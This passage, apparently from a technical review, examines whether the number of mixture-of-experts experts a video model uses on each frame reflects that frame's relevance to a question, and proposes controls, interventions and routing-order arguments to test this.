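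Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights were misleading in the recurrent model because each word's vector also contained information from other words. The same warning applies to video models. A high expert count in frame 50 may reflect information that tokens in that frame picked up from frame 10 through attention, even though the plot assigns it to frame 50.

In other respects, routing is further from an explanation than attention is. An attention weight controls how much one token contributes to another, whereas the expert count controls how much processing a token receives. A token with few experts keeps its vector, and every later token can still attend to it. The question and answer tokens can then process its content with their own experts. A per-frame plot omits that processing, so it can show a low bar for a frame that decides the answer.

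Jain and Wallace thought that "hard" attention might be more transparent because it selects a few inputs and ignores the rest, so the selected inputs must be responsible for the output. Top-k routing also makes a hard selection, but it selects experts for each token and does not exclude any frame, so its selections do not show which frames are responsible for the output.

### Testing whether the count tracks relevance

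Temporal grounding datasets provide suitable labels, in which people mark the start and end of the stretch of video that a sentence or question refers to. An analyst can then calculate how often a randomly chosen frame from inside the marked stretch has a higher expert count than one from outside it. The result is 50% if the count has no relation to the labels.

The comparison needs realistic controls. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much attention fell inside boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities, then repeated the measurement with the boxes moved elsewhere. The true boxes scored 0.037, slightly shifted ones 0.042 and distant ones 0.052, so attention matched the true boxes no better than chance. The equivalent test for video is to move the marked stretch to other times in the same clip.

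Moving the whole stretch also accounts for neighbouring frames being similar and therefore not independent samples. Suppose a clip has 100 frames, and the 20 with high counts form one unbroken run that exactly matches the marked stretch. If high counts fell on frames independently, the probability of this match would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. But high counts tend to come in runs. If the run can only slide along the clip, wrapping around at the end, it has 100 possible positions and the probability is 1 in 100. One clip therefore provides modest evidence, however many frames it has. A convincing study needs many videos and should calculate its uncertainty across them.

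Another control is a bar chart of each frame's edge density, a measure of fine detail. If edge density matches the labels as well as the expert count does, the routing plot gives no reason to think that the model's routing responds to anything beyond fine detail.

### Testing whether relevance causes the count

A correlation between routing and the relevance labels cannot show whether routing depends on relevance or on something that usually accompanies it. The most direct way to separate the two is to show the model the same video with a different question, which changes the frames' relevance without changing the images. Under causal attention, the question must come before the video, because otherwise it cannot affect how the frames are routed.

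Suppose a clip shows a painting first and a dog later, and the model uses these average numbers of real experts per token:

| | Question about the painting | Question about the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the painting | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Frames with the dog | 8.2 | 8.4 |

The painting frames lead by 0.8 with the first question and still lead by 0.3 with the second. If the two questions shift the gap by equal amounts in opposite directions, 0.55 of the original gap is there whatever the user asks, and only 0.25 depends on the question. With only the first question, the whole gap would look like a response to relevance. Rewording each question would show how much the counts vary when relevance stays the same.

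Even if the question does affect the routing, the effect might come from matching words. A prompt such as "Ignoring the painting, what colour is the dog?" mentions the painting without making it relevant. If the counts still rise on frames that show the painting, the model is responding to the mention.

Shuffling the frames tests whether position affects routing. In the painting example, the first group of bars might be high only because those frames open the video. If the frames showing the painting still have high counts after shuffling, position is not the main cause. Shuffling also changes which frames a token can attend to and destroys motion, so it suits questions about objects better than questions about actions.

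A researcher can apply the check from Adebayo and colleagues by randomising the router. For *AnyExperts*, this would mean replacing the importance network with several untrained copies in turn and redrawing the plot each time. If the bars kept their shape, they would reflect differences between the frames' vectors and not a learned policy for allocating experts. The equivalent of the random-label test takes more compute, because it requires training a model on videos paired with the wrong questions.

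One can also intervene on the token's vector, as *RouterInterp* (2026) does for the choice of expert. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the vector into features that people can often describe, then estimates how removing each feature would affect whether the router selects a given expert. Applied to the importance score, the method could show whether a feature for "matches the question" raises the count or whether only features for text and fine detail do.

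### Testing whether answers depend on the extra computation

Testing the last claim requires changing the expert counts and observing the answers. Suppose that 20 relevant frames in a clip of 100 use ten real experts per token and the other 80 use eight, for an average of 8.4. To equalise the counts, the researcher gives nine experts to 40% of the tokens in each frame and eight to the rest. To swap them, the researcher cuts the relevant frames to eight and gives ten to 20 other frames. Both changes keep total computation the same, so a drop in accuracy would come from which frames got the extra experts.

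Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because the rest of the model adapted to its own allocation during training. Keeping every count within the range seen in training reduces the problem. Training a second model with equal or random counts avoids it, but that model may compensate in other ways, so this experiment tests whether a model can do without the uneven allocation rather than whether the original model relies on it.

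Removing experts on chosen frames is a stronger intervention. Ge and colleagues used two methods to remove experts at chosen token positions. One blocks certain experts and sends the token to the next-best ones. This leaves the expert count unchanged, so it tests whether the answer needs those particular experts. The other keeps the routing but sets the removed experts' contributions to zero, which comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of computation. Testing the claim about extra computation would mean removing only the two extra experts per token. Removing all ten would test the much weaker claim that the frame needs some expert processing.

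Each removal needs a control of equal size. Ge and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random sets of the same size in each layer. A test on frames should also remove the same number of experts from irrelevant frames with similar detail. If both removals reduce accuracy equally, the drop comes from losing experts in general, and the relevant frames have no special role.

An experiment can find no effect simply because its test hardly depends on the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a large fraction of the image tokens, and scores barely fell on a widely used test of whether models report objects that are not there. Such a test cannot show whether the model needs extra experts to process the image. The researcher should therefore first black out the relevant frames and keep only the questions on which this lowers accuracy, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter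 dropped the tasks that did not need attention. Recording the probability of the correct answer also helps, because using two experts per token may shift that probability without changing the model's answer.

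## What does a larger number of experts measure?

In *AnyExperts*, the number of experts a token gets depends largely on a learned importance score. Other adaptive models set the number without such a score. Some add experts until their combined probability is high enough, and some let null experts fill part of a fixed number of slots. In others, each expert selects its own tokens. A high count means something different under each rule, so a patch of blank wall could get the most experts under one rule and none under another.

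### Top-p routing

Huang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, proposed top-p routing to give difficult inputs more computation. The router computes a probability for each expert, as in top-k routing, and ranks the experts from the most to the least probable. It then runs the smallest number whose probabilities add up to a threshold p:

count = smallest k for which P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ ≥ p

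Suppose a layer has eight experts and p = 0.7. For a patch that shows part of a face, one expert has a logit of 4 and the other seven have logits of 0. The softmax gives the first expert a probability of 0.89, which exceeds p, so only one expert runs. For a patch of blank wall, all eight logits are 0 and every expert has a probability of 0.125. Five experts have a combined probability of only 0.625, so six run.

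Huang and colleagues interpret each probability as the model's confidence that an expert can handle the token. When confidence is low, the rule adds experts to make the result more reliable. But a flat distribution shows only that the router has no strong preference. The token may be ambiguous, several experts may suit it equally well, or it may come from a dull patch that contains too little to favour any expert. In each case the count measures the router's uncertainty, and the blank wall gets six times as many experts as the face.

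The count also depends on how far apart the logits are, even when their order stays the same. With p = 0.7, logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give two experts. Doubling all four logits gives one expert, and dividing the original logits by four gives three.

Training affects these gaps. Huang and colleagues saw a risk that the model would learn to spread its probabilities evenly, because this would give it more experts and could reduce its errors. With p = 0.5, a uniform distribution activates half of all experts. They therefore added a small penalty on entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal:

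penalty = −0.0001 · Σ Pᵢ · log Pᵢ

In their model, which has 16 experts per layer, the average number of active experts fell during training and was below two after 60 billion tokens. The penalty and ordinary learning could both have concentrated the router's probabilities on fewer experts. The number of experts active on a frame therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. In *DTop-p MoE* (2025), it also depends on a controller that keeps the average near a target instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

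### Top-p routing on video

*Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) applies top-p routing to a model that processes text, images, audio and video. Each layer has four routed experts, a null expert that outputs zero, and two small shared experts that run for every token. A token can use between zero and three routed experts. The paper gives 0.7 as an example top-p threshold.

The null expert is ranked with the routed ones, so a low count can have two causes. If the null expert has a probability of 0.75, it reaches the threshold alone and no routed expert runs. If a routed expert has that probability, it runs alone. The count rises to two or three when the router spreads its probabilities over several routed experts. An average per frame mixes these cases. For example, a frame whose tokens all use one routed expert has the same average as a frame where half the tokens use none and half use two.

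The model normally samples one frame per second and resizes every frame to the same resolution, so each frame has the same number of tokens. This would make a per-frame plot easy to interpret, but the published analysis groups tokens by layer and by task. In that analysis, the number of tokens with several experts is high in layers 1 to 3, drops in layers 4 to 6, reaches a long main peak in layers 7 to 21, and then declines.

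Video and audio have a stronger "initial peak" in the number of experts used than still images do. "Initial" refers to the first layers of the network, not the opening frames. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* attributes the difference to the demands of processing space and time together. Resolution could also contribute, since the model can divide a still image into several high-resolution tiles but reduces each video frame to the smallest size the encoder accepts. Blurrier patches might make the router's probabilities more even across experts, in which case top-p routing would select more of them.

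The analysis also found that early layers use nearly the same experts for every task, while the experts used in deeper layers differ more between tasks. This supports the claim that computation varies with depth and type of input. The analysis does not compare relevant with irrelevant frames, so it does not test whether the number of experts varies with a frame's relevance.

### Null experts

*AdaMoE* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) keeps top-k routing but adds null experts and raises k. In the paper's illustration, the router picks four experts for every token. One token gets three real experts and one null expert, and another gets one real expert and three null ones. The average is still two real experts per token, as in the top-2 model that AdaMoE replaces.

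Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, show that null experts can work as a threshold. Their router computes one null logit and enters many copies of it in the ranking. A real expert can win a slot only if its logit exceeds the null logit:

count = number of real experts with logits above the null logit, up to k

The table applies both rules to the same logits. It adds a third patch, which suits four of the eight experts, and assumes a null logit of 0.5.

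| Patch | Logits of the eight experts | Top-p, p = 0.7 | Null experts, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits one expert | one 4, seven 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suits four experts | four 2, four 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Suits none | eight 0 | 6 | 0 |

The rules agree on the first two patches and disagree completely on the third. The difference would be less clear-cut in trained models, because each router adapts its logits to its own rule. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to prefer the zero in the last row, because a token that fits none of the experts may be handled better if it bypasses the layer. Top-p routing instead adds experts when the fit is poor.

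The output of the null expert also affects the count. Jin and colleagues use zero experts, which output nothing; copy experts, which return the token's vector; and constant experts, which mix that vector with a learned one. Kilian and colleagues first tried copy experts and found that tokens tended to use either real experts in almost all their slots or copies in almost all of them. They explain that mixing the two dilutes the layer's output. If half the weight goes to copies, half of the output is the old vector, and the model can avoid this dilution by choosing one kind of expert for all slots. In some runs, the model sent nearly all image tokens to copy experts within the first few hundred training steps.

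*AnyExperts* also uses null experts that return the vector unchanged. They fill a smaller share of the slots, about a fifth, so dilution should have less effect. But dilution still influences the router's choice between real and null experts, regardless of how much processing a patch needs.

### What load balancing fixes

Left to itself, a model tends to make little use of null experts, according to the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Load balancing forces it to use them. If a layer has N real and M null options and training makes their use equal, the average is

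average count = k · N / (N + M)

With 64 real experts, 64 null copies and k = 8, the average is four. Nothing about the videos enters this formula.

In the design by Jin and colleagues, the constant τ sets how strongly training discourages the use of null experts. For a layer with 16 real and four null experts, their formula for the amount of computation implies that real experts fill 75% of the slots when τ = 0.75 and 29% when τ = 0.1. Two models could therefore show very different counts of real experts on the same frame because their designers chose different values of τ.

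LongCat-Flash, a language model with 560 billion parameters, instead uses a controller that adds a correction to each real expert's routing score. The controller raises the correction when the expert receives fewer tokens than planned and lowers it when the expert receives more. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average settled within 1% of the target of eight real experts per token, but the count still varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation that grew to three.

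An average of eight experts therefore shows only that the controller works. The useful information is which tokens use more experts than average and which use fewer. Like a load-balancing penalty, the controller operates on whole batches, so every frame of a busy video could be above the average and every frame of a static one below it.

### Which text tokens get more experts

In text, researchers can easily check whether extra experts go to important or difficult material by listing the words that get the most and the fewest. Huang and colleagues sampled seven million tokens and ranked the common ones by the average number of experts each one received. Only 10 of the 100 tokens with the most experts were complete words, compared with 51 of the 100 with the fewest. The researchers suggest that a fragment such as "tr" gets many experts because it can begin words as different as "tree", "trick"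 and "trouble".

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses another adaptive rule. Its router gives each expert its own probability of selection, then runs the most probable set of experts whose size lies within fixed limits. So every expert with a probability above one half runs, unless this would break the limits. Across 656,000 tokens, rarer tokens used more experts than frequent ones.

| Model | More experts | Fewer experts |
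|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, top-p | Fragments such as "tr" and "frac" | "to", "that", "and", "show" |
| Zhao and colleagues, most probable set | Rare tokens, punctuation, fragments | Numerals, words with concrete meanings |
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, null experts, first layer | Most other words | Function words, numbers, punctuation |

Some tokens get similar numbers of experts across models, such as numbers in the last two rows, but punctuation gets among the most experts in one model and among the fewest in another. The rules may not be the only cause, since the models also differ in size and training data. Still, extra experts can't always mark importance, because punctuation would then be both important and unimportant.

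Difficulty does not consistently explain the number of experts used either. Huang and colleagues' model used 1.87 experts per token on a set of hard reasoning problems and between 1.72 and 1.76 on four easier sets. Zhao and colleagues also describe their allocation as a response to difficulty, yet their model used the fewest experts on mathematical word problems (80% of the usual eight), compared with 82% on translation and 84.5% on legal text. LongCat-Flash used more real experts for English tokens than for mathematical or Chinese tokens. Jin and colleagues report that simpler tasks do not necessarily use fewer experts.

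An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that the number of experts used depends on the rule that turns the router's scores into a count. They took a model trained with exactly eight experts per token and, without changing the router, applied a rule at test time that allowed between four and eight. The model then used 5.04 experts per token on average.

### Image tokens and text tokens

The study by Kilian and colleagues comes closest to video because their models process images and text together. They converted small Qwen3 language models into mixture-of-experts models with 64 real experts per layer and trained versions with different numbers of null copies. For each token, they measured the share of its slots that real experts filled.

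Image tokens made up 78% of the input. Without null experts, they also received 78% of the expert computation, because every token used the same number of experts. In the version with the most null copies, real experts filled 4% of the slots for image tokens and 22% of the slots for text tokens. Text therefore received 60% of the expert computation, although it made up 22% of the tokens. One figure caption in the paper gives slightly different values (74% image tokens, and 19% of slots for text), but the pattern is the same.

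Load balancing required many slots to go to null experts, while the main objective penalised prediction errors. The best way to satisfy both was to use null experts on the tokens where losing real experts did the least harm. Kilian and colleagues argue that these were mainly image tokens because pictures contain many blank or repetitive patches, while text is denser. The model learned this pattern without labels identifying image tokens or a training objective that specifically reduced computation on them.

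The training objective may have favoured text for another reason. Models of this kind usually learn to predict only text, so an expert that runs on a text token can improve a prediction directly, while one that runs on an image token helps only if later tokens use its output through attention. Image tokens could therefore receive fewer experts even if they were not redundant.

Load balancing also missed its target in this version. Real experts should have filled 17% of all slots, but the two percentages imply an average of about 8%. Kilian and colleagues describe the target as a soft constraint that training encourages but does not enforce.

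Within images, prominent regions received more computation than the background. A scanned page full of text used more than twice the average computation of a page with large white areas. Early layers concentrated computation on text and meaningful objects, while the last layer spread it over the whole image. In one example, changing the prompt changed the pattern for the same image, so the image alone does not determine the allocation.

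With many null copies, most tokens received no real experts. In the most extreme version, more than 60% received none, although each token had 12 slots. A frame's total then depends mainly on how many of its patches receive any real experts. For example, if each patch of a painting uses eight real experts, each patch of the surrounding wall uses none, and the painting covers 10 of 100 patches, the frame averages 0.8 experts per token. If the camera moves closer and the painting covers 40 patches, the average rises to 3.2, although the painting is no more relevant.

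### Expert-choice routing

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection. Each expert has a fixed number of places and takes the tokens with the highest scores for that expert. A token's count is the number of experts that take it:

total selections = number of experts × places per expert

This total is the same for a dull video and an eventful one. If one frame gains selections, other tokens must lose them.

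Suppose an expert selects the two tokens with the highest scores. If the two tokens of frame A score 0.6 and 0.5, and those of frame B score 0.4 and 0.3, the expert selects both tokens from frame A. If the clip also contains frame C, whose tokens score 0.9 and 0.8, the expert selects those two instead and none from frame A, even though frame A's image and scores have not changed. With this kind of routing, a high number of experts for a frame means that its tokens outscored the others present, which may include tokens from other videos if the experts select from a whole batch.

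The competition also lets later tokens affect earlier ones. Under causal attention, a question after the video cannot change the frames' vectors, but under expert-choice routing its tokens could still take places in experts that a frame would otherwise have had. The number of experts the frame gets would then depend on the question, without any comparison between the question and the image.

The same property makes the rule awkward for models that generate text. Kilian and colleagues explain that during training, the experts choose among all tokens of a sequence, including ones that do not exist yet when the model writes an answer. Zeng and colleagues reject expert-choice routing for this reason and present null experts as a way to vary the number of experts without using future tokens.

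### Other causes of a high count on a frame

Even when the rule is known, a relevant frame may get a high expert count for reasons other than its relevance. Five other explanations fit the kind of plot in *AnyExperts*, and a researcher can test each one by editing the video. The tests assume that the question comes before the video in the input.

Visual detail is the most obvious alternative to relevance as an explanation for the number of experts, given Kilian and colleagues' results on prominent regions. A researcher could test this by adding a patterned curtain to frames that have no bearing on the question. The number of experts used on those frames should rise if it depends on detail, but change little if it depends on relevance. Enlarging the relevant object in some frames would show whether its size matters. Under top-p routing, more detail could instead lower the number of experts,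 because a distinctive patch may clearly suit one expert, while a blank patch may suit none and so be sent to several.

On-screen text needs a separate test, since it may attract more experts because of its fine lines or because the model processes the words. Suppose the question is about the colour of a dog, and the researcher adds a news ticker about the weather to half of the frames without the dog. If the model responds to text, those frames should have higher expert counts than the other frames without the dog. Replacing the ticker's words with scrambled letters of the same size would then help show whether the increase depends on the words or only on the shapes of the letters. The result could differ between layers, since early layers in Kilian and colleagues' models concentrated more on text than the last layer did.

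Novelty could explain why the bars in the painting example rise when the painting returns after a long absence. A token can draw on earlier frames through attention, so its vector may differ depending on whether its content is new or repeated. If novelty causes the rise, the expert count should fall while the painting stays in view, and an irrelevant cut to a new room should also raise it. If relevance causes it, the count should stay high for as long as the painting is needed. Zhao and colleagues' finding about rare tokens supports the novelty explanation only indirectly, because it concerns how rare a token is in text overall, not whether it is new in a particular passage.

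The first group of high bars could be high because it comes at the start of the sequence, where tokens have few earlier tokens as context. Adding ten seconds of unrelated footage before the clip would test this and, unlike shuffling, would preserve the order and motion of the original frames. The high bars should move to the new footage if position is the cause, and stay with the painting if relevance is the cause.

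Finally, the count may rise because a frame's content was rare in training. Footage from a thermal camera, for example, may produce vectors unlike those common in training, and the router may then give the experts similar scores. One could test this by inserting thermal footage that is irrelevant to the question, then training the model further on thermal footage. If this explanation is right, the training should reduce the footage's effect on the count, even though the footage is still irrelevant.

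The direction of this effect should depend on the routing rule. Under top-p routing, an uncertain router spreads probability over more experts, so it activates more of them. With null experts, the same uncertainty can leave every real expert below the null logit, which lowers the count. If a top-p model and a null-expert model were given the same videos and questions, relevance could not explain why unfamiliar frames had high counts in the first and low counts in the second. The difference would come from how the two rules handle uncertainty.

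## Can the experts used on a frame depend on the question?

The tests for detail, novelty and position assume that the question comes before the video, but many video models put the video first. Under causal attention, the question then cannot affect how the model processes the frames, so the frames' routing record is the same whatever the user asks.

### Why a later question cannot change the routing

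Suppose the input consists of video tokens followed by a question. Let hᵢ(l) be the vector of token i after layer l, and hᵢ(0) its vector at the input. The claim is that, for every video token i and every layer l, hᵢ(l) does not depend on the question. The proof is by induction on l, first for the input and then for each layer, assuming the claim holds for the layer before it.

A video token's input vector hᵢ(0) depends only on the pixels and the token's position in the sequence. The question affects neither, so hᵢ(0) is the same for both questions.

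Now assume that the claim holds after layer l. In the next layer, attention adds the following mix to token i:

aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ · U hⱼ(l), with the sum taken over j ≤ i

Here U is a learned matrix, and the weights wᵢⱼ depend only on the vectors of tokens 1 to i. If token i belongs to the video, so do all the tokens before it. By assumption, the vectors of all these tokens are the same for both questions, so aᵢ is the same too. The router uses only token i's updated vector, so it computes the same scores and selects the same experts with the same weights. Those experts turn the same vector into the same output, so hᵢ(l + 1) is also the same for both questions. Repeating this step extends the claim to the last layer.

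The proof holds for any rule that routes each token using only that token's vector. This includes top-k and top-p routing, null experts, and the importance score in *AnyExperts*. The proof also holds for models that let the patches of one frame attend to each other in both directions, because those patches all still come before the question. The extra visual features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first three layers don't change the result, because they come from the vision encoder.

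This result is derived from the architecture rather than from experiments. It holds only if the software processes the same frames at the same resolution for both questions and any text before the video is identical. Rounding errors can differ slightly between runs and occasionally swap two experts with nearly equal scores, but these swaps don't depend on the question's meaning. Software for running language models already relies on the same property when it stores the results for a long video and reuses them for a follow-up question.

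### One video with two questions

A toy model with one attention layer shows the effect of the order. A clip has two frames, each a single token with two numbers, one for "painting" and one for "dog". The painting frame starts as (1, 0) and the dog frame as (0, 1). The question is also a single token, (1, 0) if it is about the painting and (0, 1) if it is about the dog.

Attention adds to each token the unweighted average of all the tokens it can attend to, including itself. The router then assigns the token two experts if the larger of the token's two numbers is above 1.6, and one expert otherwise.

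When the video comes before the question, neither frame's calculation includes the question. The painting frame has only itself to average, so it becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0). The dog frame adds the average of both frames and becomes (0, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 1.5).

When a question about the dog comes first, the painting frame adds the average of the question and itself to its own vector, which becomes (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). The dog frame adds the average of all three tokens and becomes (0, 1) + (0.33, 0.67) = (0.33, 1.67).

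| Order | Question about | Painting frame | Dog frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video first | The painting | 2.00, two experts | 1.50, one expert |
| Video first | The dog | 2.00, two experts | 1.50, one expert |
| Question first | The painting | 2.00, two experts | 1.33, one expert |
| Question first | The dog | 1.50, one expert | 1.67, two experts |

If a researcher puts the video before the question and asks only about the painting, the plot matches relevance perfectly. Asking about the dog would produce the same plot, even though the frame that gets the extra expert is now the irrelevant one.

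### The prompt order in AnyExperts

*AnyExperts* does not state whether its prompts put the video or the question first. Its final model follows the training protocol of Ming-Omni, an earlier Ant Group model that processes text, images, audio and video. Ming-Omni concatenates the encoders' outputs with the text tokens, but *Ming-Omni* (2025) does not specify the order either.

The sample code in inclusionAI's *Ming-Lite-Omni* (2025), the model card for a smaller version that Ant Group released, gives a better indication. Its video example puts a yoga clip before the question "What is the woman doing?", and its image example puts a photograph of flowers before the question about them. Instructions to reason in writing before answering also go after the image. The speech recognition example instead puts the request to transcribe before the recording, so the format allows both orders.

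Placing the visual input before the question is common. The example code for Gemma 4 uses this order, as does the sample code for the video model *Light-Omni*.

*AnyExperts* therefore probably puts the video before the question, but the evidence does not establish this. The sample code is for a related model with a different base language model, and the training data may mix both orders.

If the video came first, the bars in the painting example would have been the same for a question about the floor. Relevant frames could still activate more experts, as Gao and colleagues state, but the question could not be the reason. If the question came first, it could have influenced the bars, but the published examples do not test whether it did.

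Anyone who can run the model could check this with the question-swap test. Different expert records for the same frames would show that the question affects which experts are used on them, while identical records across many clips and questions would strongly suggest that it does not.

### What a match can mean when the video comes first

If a model processes the video before the question, the number of experts it uses on a frame can match the frame's relevance to the question only when the relevant content would raise that number whatever the question was. This can still happen often, because people tend to ask about things that stand out.

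Training can strengthen the match. The answer tokens attend to the frames, so training on the answers also adjusts the parts of the network that process frames. The importance network could learn to give high scores to content that is often useful for answering questions, such as signs, faces or a large object in the foreground. Its scores would then reflect what users usually ask about, but not the current question.

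Suppose 80% of the questions about a collection of museum videos concern the paintings. A model that always uses more experts on frames with paintings would favor the relevant frames for 80% of the questions. In a test, its routing would agree with human labels of the relevant frames well above chance, even though the routing never depended on the question.

Questions about inconspicuous things are therefore more informative. If a clip shows a large painting and a small fire extinguisher, a question about the extinguisher distinguishes the effect of relevance from that of prominence. In a video-first model, this question cannot raise the expert count on the frames that show the extinguisher.

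### How the question can reach the frames

The simplest way to make frame routing depend on the question is to place the question before the video. Repeating the question before and after the video has the same effect. Other text before the video can also influence frame routing, such as a system prompt that asks the model to look for safety hazards, or a question the user asked earlier in the conversation, before uploading the clip.

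A frame's tokens can also attend to a question that comes after them if the attention mask allows it. Some models let all parts of the prompt attend to each other and apply the causal mask only to the text they generate.

The question can also affect which experts process a frame when routing depends on the whole batch. Under expert-choice routing, the question's tokens can take places that frame tokens would otherwise fill. Limits on how many tokens an expert can process may have a similar effect, depending on which tokens the software drops when an expert is full.

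The software can also use the question before the language model runs, by choosing which frames to include or how many tokens each one gets. The tests of Ming-Lite-Omni instead used 128 evenly spaced frames from each video, so the question did not affect the choice of frames.

In an example from Kilian and colleagues, changing the prompt changed the allocation within the same image. Their routing rule works on each token separately, so if the software processed the image the same way both times, some of the prompt must have come before the image, or the mask must have let image tokens attend to later text.

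### Computation after the frames

Even in a video-first model, routing can depend on the question at the question and answer tokens. These tokens can use information from every frame, so the model can compare the question with the video there. If the image came first, the importance scores that *AnyExperts* shows for words in the prompt could therefore reflect the image as well as the text.

This computation is usually a small part of the total. Suppose the input is 128 frames of 66 tokens each and a 20-token question, and the answer is 50 tokens. The frames are then 8,448 tokens and the text is 70. If each token uses between eight and twelve slots, the frames use at least 67,584 slots in each layer. Raising the text from eight slots per token to twelve adds 280 slots, or about 0.4% of that number. The share is larger in models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

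This computation is hard to add to a per-frame plot. One could divide an answer token's experts among the frames according to its attention weights, but the plot would then be subject to the uncertainty about what attention weights explain.

### Designs that use the question to process frames

Some video systems are designed to use the question when processing frames. They differ in what they allocate, and only some vary the amount of computation.

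Kim, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering*, present QA-TIGER, a network that answers questions about videos of musical performances. It divides each video into one-second segments and selects its answer from a fixed list. A fusion step combines each frame with the rest of the video, the audio and the question:

v′ = v + SA(v) + CA(v, a) + CA(v, q)

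Here v stands for the frames, a for the audio and q for the words of the question. SA is attention among the frames, and CA is attention from the frames to the audio or the words. Every frame therefore carries information about the question before the network sets any expert weights.

QA-TIGER then combines seven experts:

output = Σ rᵢ · gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), with the sum taken over the seven experts

The router gives each expert one weight, rᵢ, for the whole video. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve over time, gᵢ, determines which part of the video the expert emphasises. The question influences the weights and the position and width of each curve.

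An algorithm in the supplement to *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* limits how far the curves can move. With seven experts, the default centres lie at 1/14, 3/14 and so on up to 13/14 of the video, and each can shift by at most 1/14 of its length. In a one-minute clip, the fourth curve is centred at 30 seconds by default and can move about 4.3 seconds in either direction. The curves can be wide, so a question about the whole performance can lead to high weights throughout it.

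QA-TIGER runs all seven experts on the whole video for every question. It therefore allocates weights over time, while the amount of expert computation stays the same. The supplement lists the fixed number of experts as a limitation and proposes adapting the number to the content.

The weights are easier to interpret than an expert count because they show how much each second counts toward the combined result. But the fusion step mixes the frames before the weighting, so the weights do not show which frames the information originally came from.

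Kim and colleagues give examples in which the weights fit the question. For a question about the number of saxophones, frames that clearly show all five players get more weight than side views. They also show one video with two different questions, but that figure plots attention to the words of each question, not the weights over time, so it does not show how the weighting of the same seconds changes with the question.

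Removing the fusion step lowered accuracy from 77.62% to 76.05%, so introducing the question early does seem to help. But sensible weights do not guarantee a correct answer. When asked whether a trumpet plays throughout one video, the network concentrated its audio weights on the parts where the trumpet was most prominent but still answered incorrectly. The supplement attributes the error to loud cheering in the last five seconds.

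### Scoring frames before the main model runs

*VideoRouter* (Lin, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the question to decide how many visual tokens each frame gets, but its routers do not choose experts. The main system builds on InternVL3-8B, an existing model for images and video.

A router first classifies the question. If the question needs a broad view of the video, the system compresses all frames equally. If the question depends on particular moments, a second router scores each frame. Frames with a score above 0.5 keep their full resolution, and the others lose most of their detail. If the tokens still exceed the limit, the system drops low-scoring frames first.

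To score a frame, the system places the question after the frame's tokens and passes both through a copy of the language model's first four layers. If the copied layers keep their causal mask, the frame's vectors do not depend on the question. The question's tokens can still attend to the frame, and a small additional network combines all the tokens into a relevance score. The system calculates this score before the main model processes the video, so the score can change how the frame enters that model.

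A frame in this system has 256 tokens at full resolution. Compressing it to 64 tokens would cut its feed-forward computation to a quarter. In a top-8 mixture-of-experts model, this would reduce the frame's expert selections from 2,048 to 512 per layer. Differences in token count can therefore create much larger differences between frames than the range of eight to twelve slots in *AnyExperts*.

The scores are also readable because Lin and colleagues, unlike *AnyExperts*, trained the router on frames labelled as relevant or irrelevant. They produced 200,664 labelled questions by using AI models to write questions about videos and test which frames each question needed. Two people then checked 250 of the frame labels and agreed with 88.4%. Many disagreements were about neighbouring frames that showed nearly the same evidence.

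With two copied layers, the frame router reached 78.5% accuracy on 2,500 test samples. Four layers raised this to 83.4%, and more layers raised it to about 84.5% at most. How good these results are depends on what share of the test frames were relevant. If 75% were irrelevant, a router that rejected every frame would be 75% accurate.

The allocation also appears to improve answers. On LongVideoBench, a set of questions about long videos, the full system scored 61.9%. Compressing all frames equally scored 58.9%, and using a standard image-text model to rank frames by their similarity to the question scored 59.7%. All three methods started from the same 64 frames and had the same token limit.

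A high score therefore shows that a classifier trained to judge relevance rated the frame as relevant, and it has a known effect on the frame's resolution. It does not prove that the answer came from that frame, because low-scoring frames usually remain in the input at lower resolution and the main model can still use them. For questions that need a broad view, the system does not use the scores, so its allocation does not indicate which frames matter.

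### Varying expert counts at output tokens

Of these designs, TimeExpert (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to adaptive expert routing. It is built to find events in a video that match a text query. For each event, it generates a timestamp, a score for how noteworthy the moment is, and a caption. Its gating rule distinguishes between the corresponding time, score and text tokens.

For each expert, the router measures the similarity s between the token's vector and a vector that represents the expert. It also uses A, the rate at which tokens of the same type have activated experts in the past. The expert runs if

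(s + αA) / (1 + α) > G

where α sets the influence of the token type and G is a threshold that the model learns for each expert. (The published formula applies a sigmoid to both sides, which does not change the comparison.) Since any number of experts can pass their thresholds, the expert count varies.

Suppose α = 0.5, and an expert with a threshold of 0.25 has a similarity of 0.2 to each of two tokens, a time token with A = 0.6 and a text token with A = 0.1. The expert runs for the time token, whose value is 0.33, but not for the text token, whose value is 0.17. Because the similarities are equal, the tokens' type alone explains the difference. Training adds experts when too many tokens match none of the existing ones and removes experts that rarely run, so the number of experts that run also depends on this history.

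The model adds time and score tokens to the visual tokens of each sampled frame and generates new ones for the events it finds. Yang and colleagues present the varying number of experts as a way to separate these kinds of task, not as a measure of which frames are relevant. Their plot of expert assignments also compares time, score and text tokens. It comes from an ordinary top-k version of the model, so it shows which experts run but not how their number varies.

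The generated tokens come after both the query and the video, so their experts can depend on both. An analyst could plot the number of experts used for each generated timestamp against the corresponding time in the video. A high bar at 42 seconds would then show that the model used many experts to write "42 seconds", not that the frame at 42 seconds received more computation.

| Design | What it allocates | What a plot over time would show |
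|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | Weights on seven experts that always run | How strongly each second enters the combined result |
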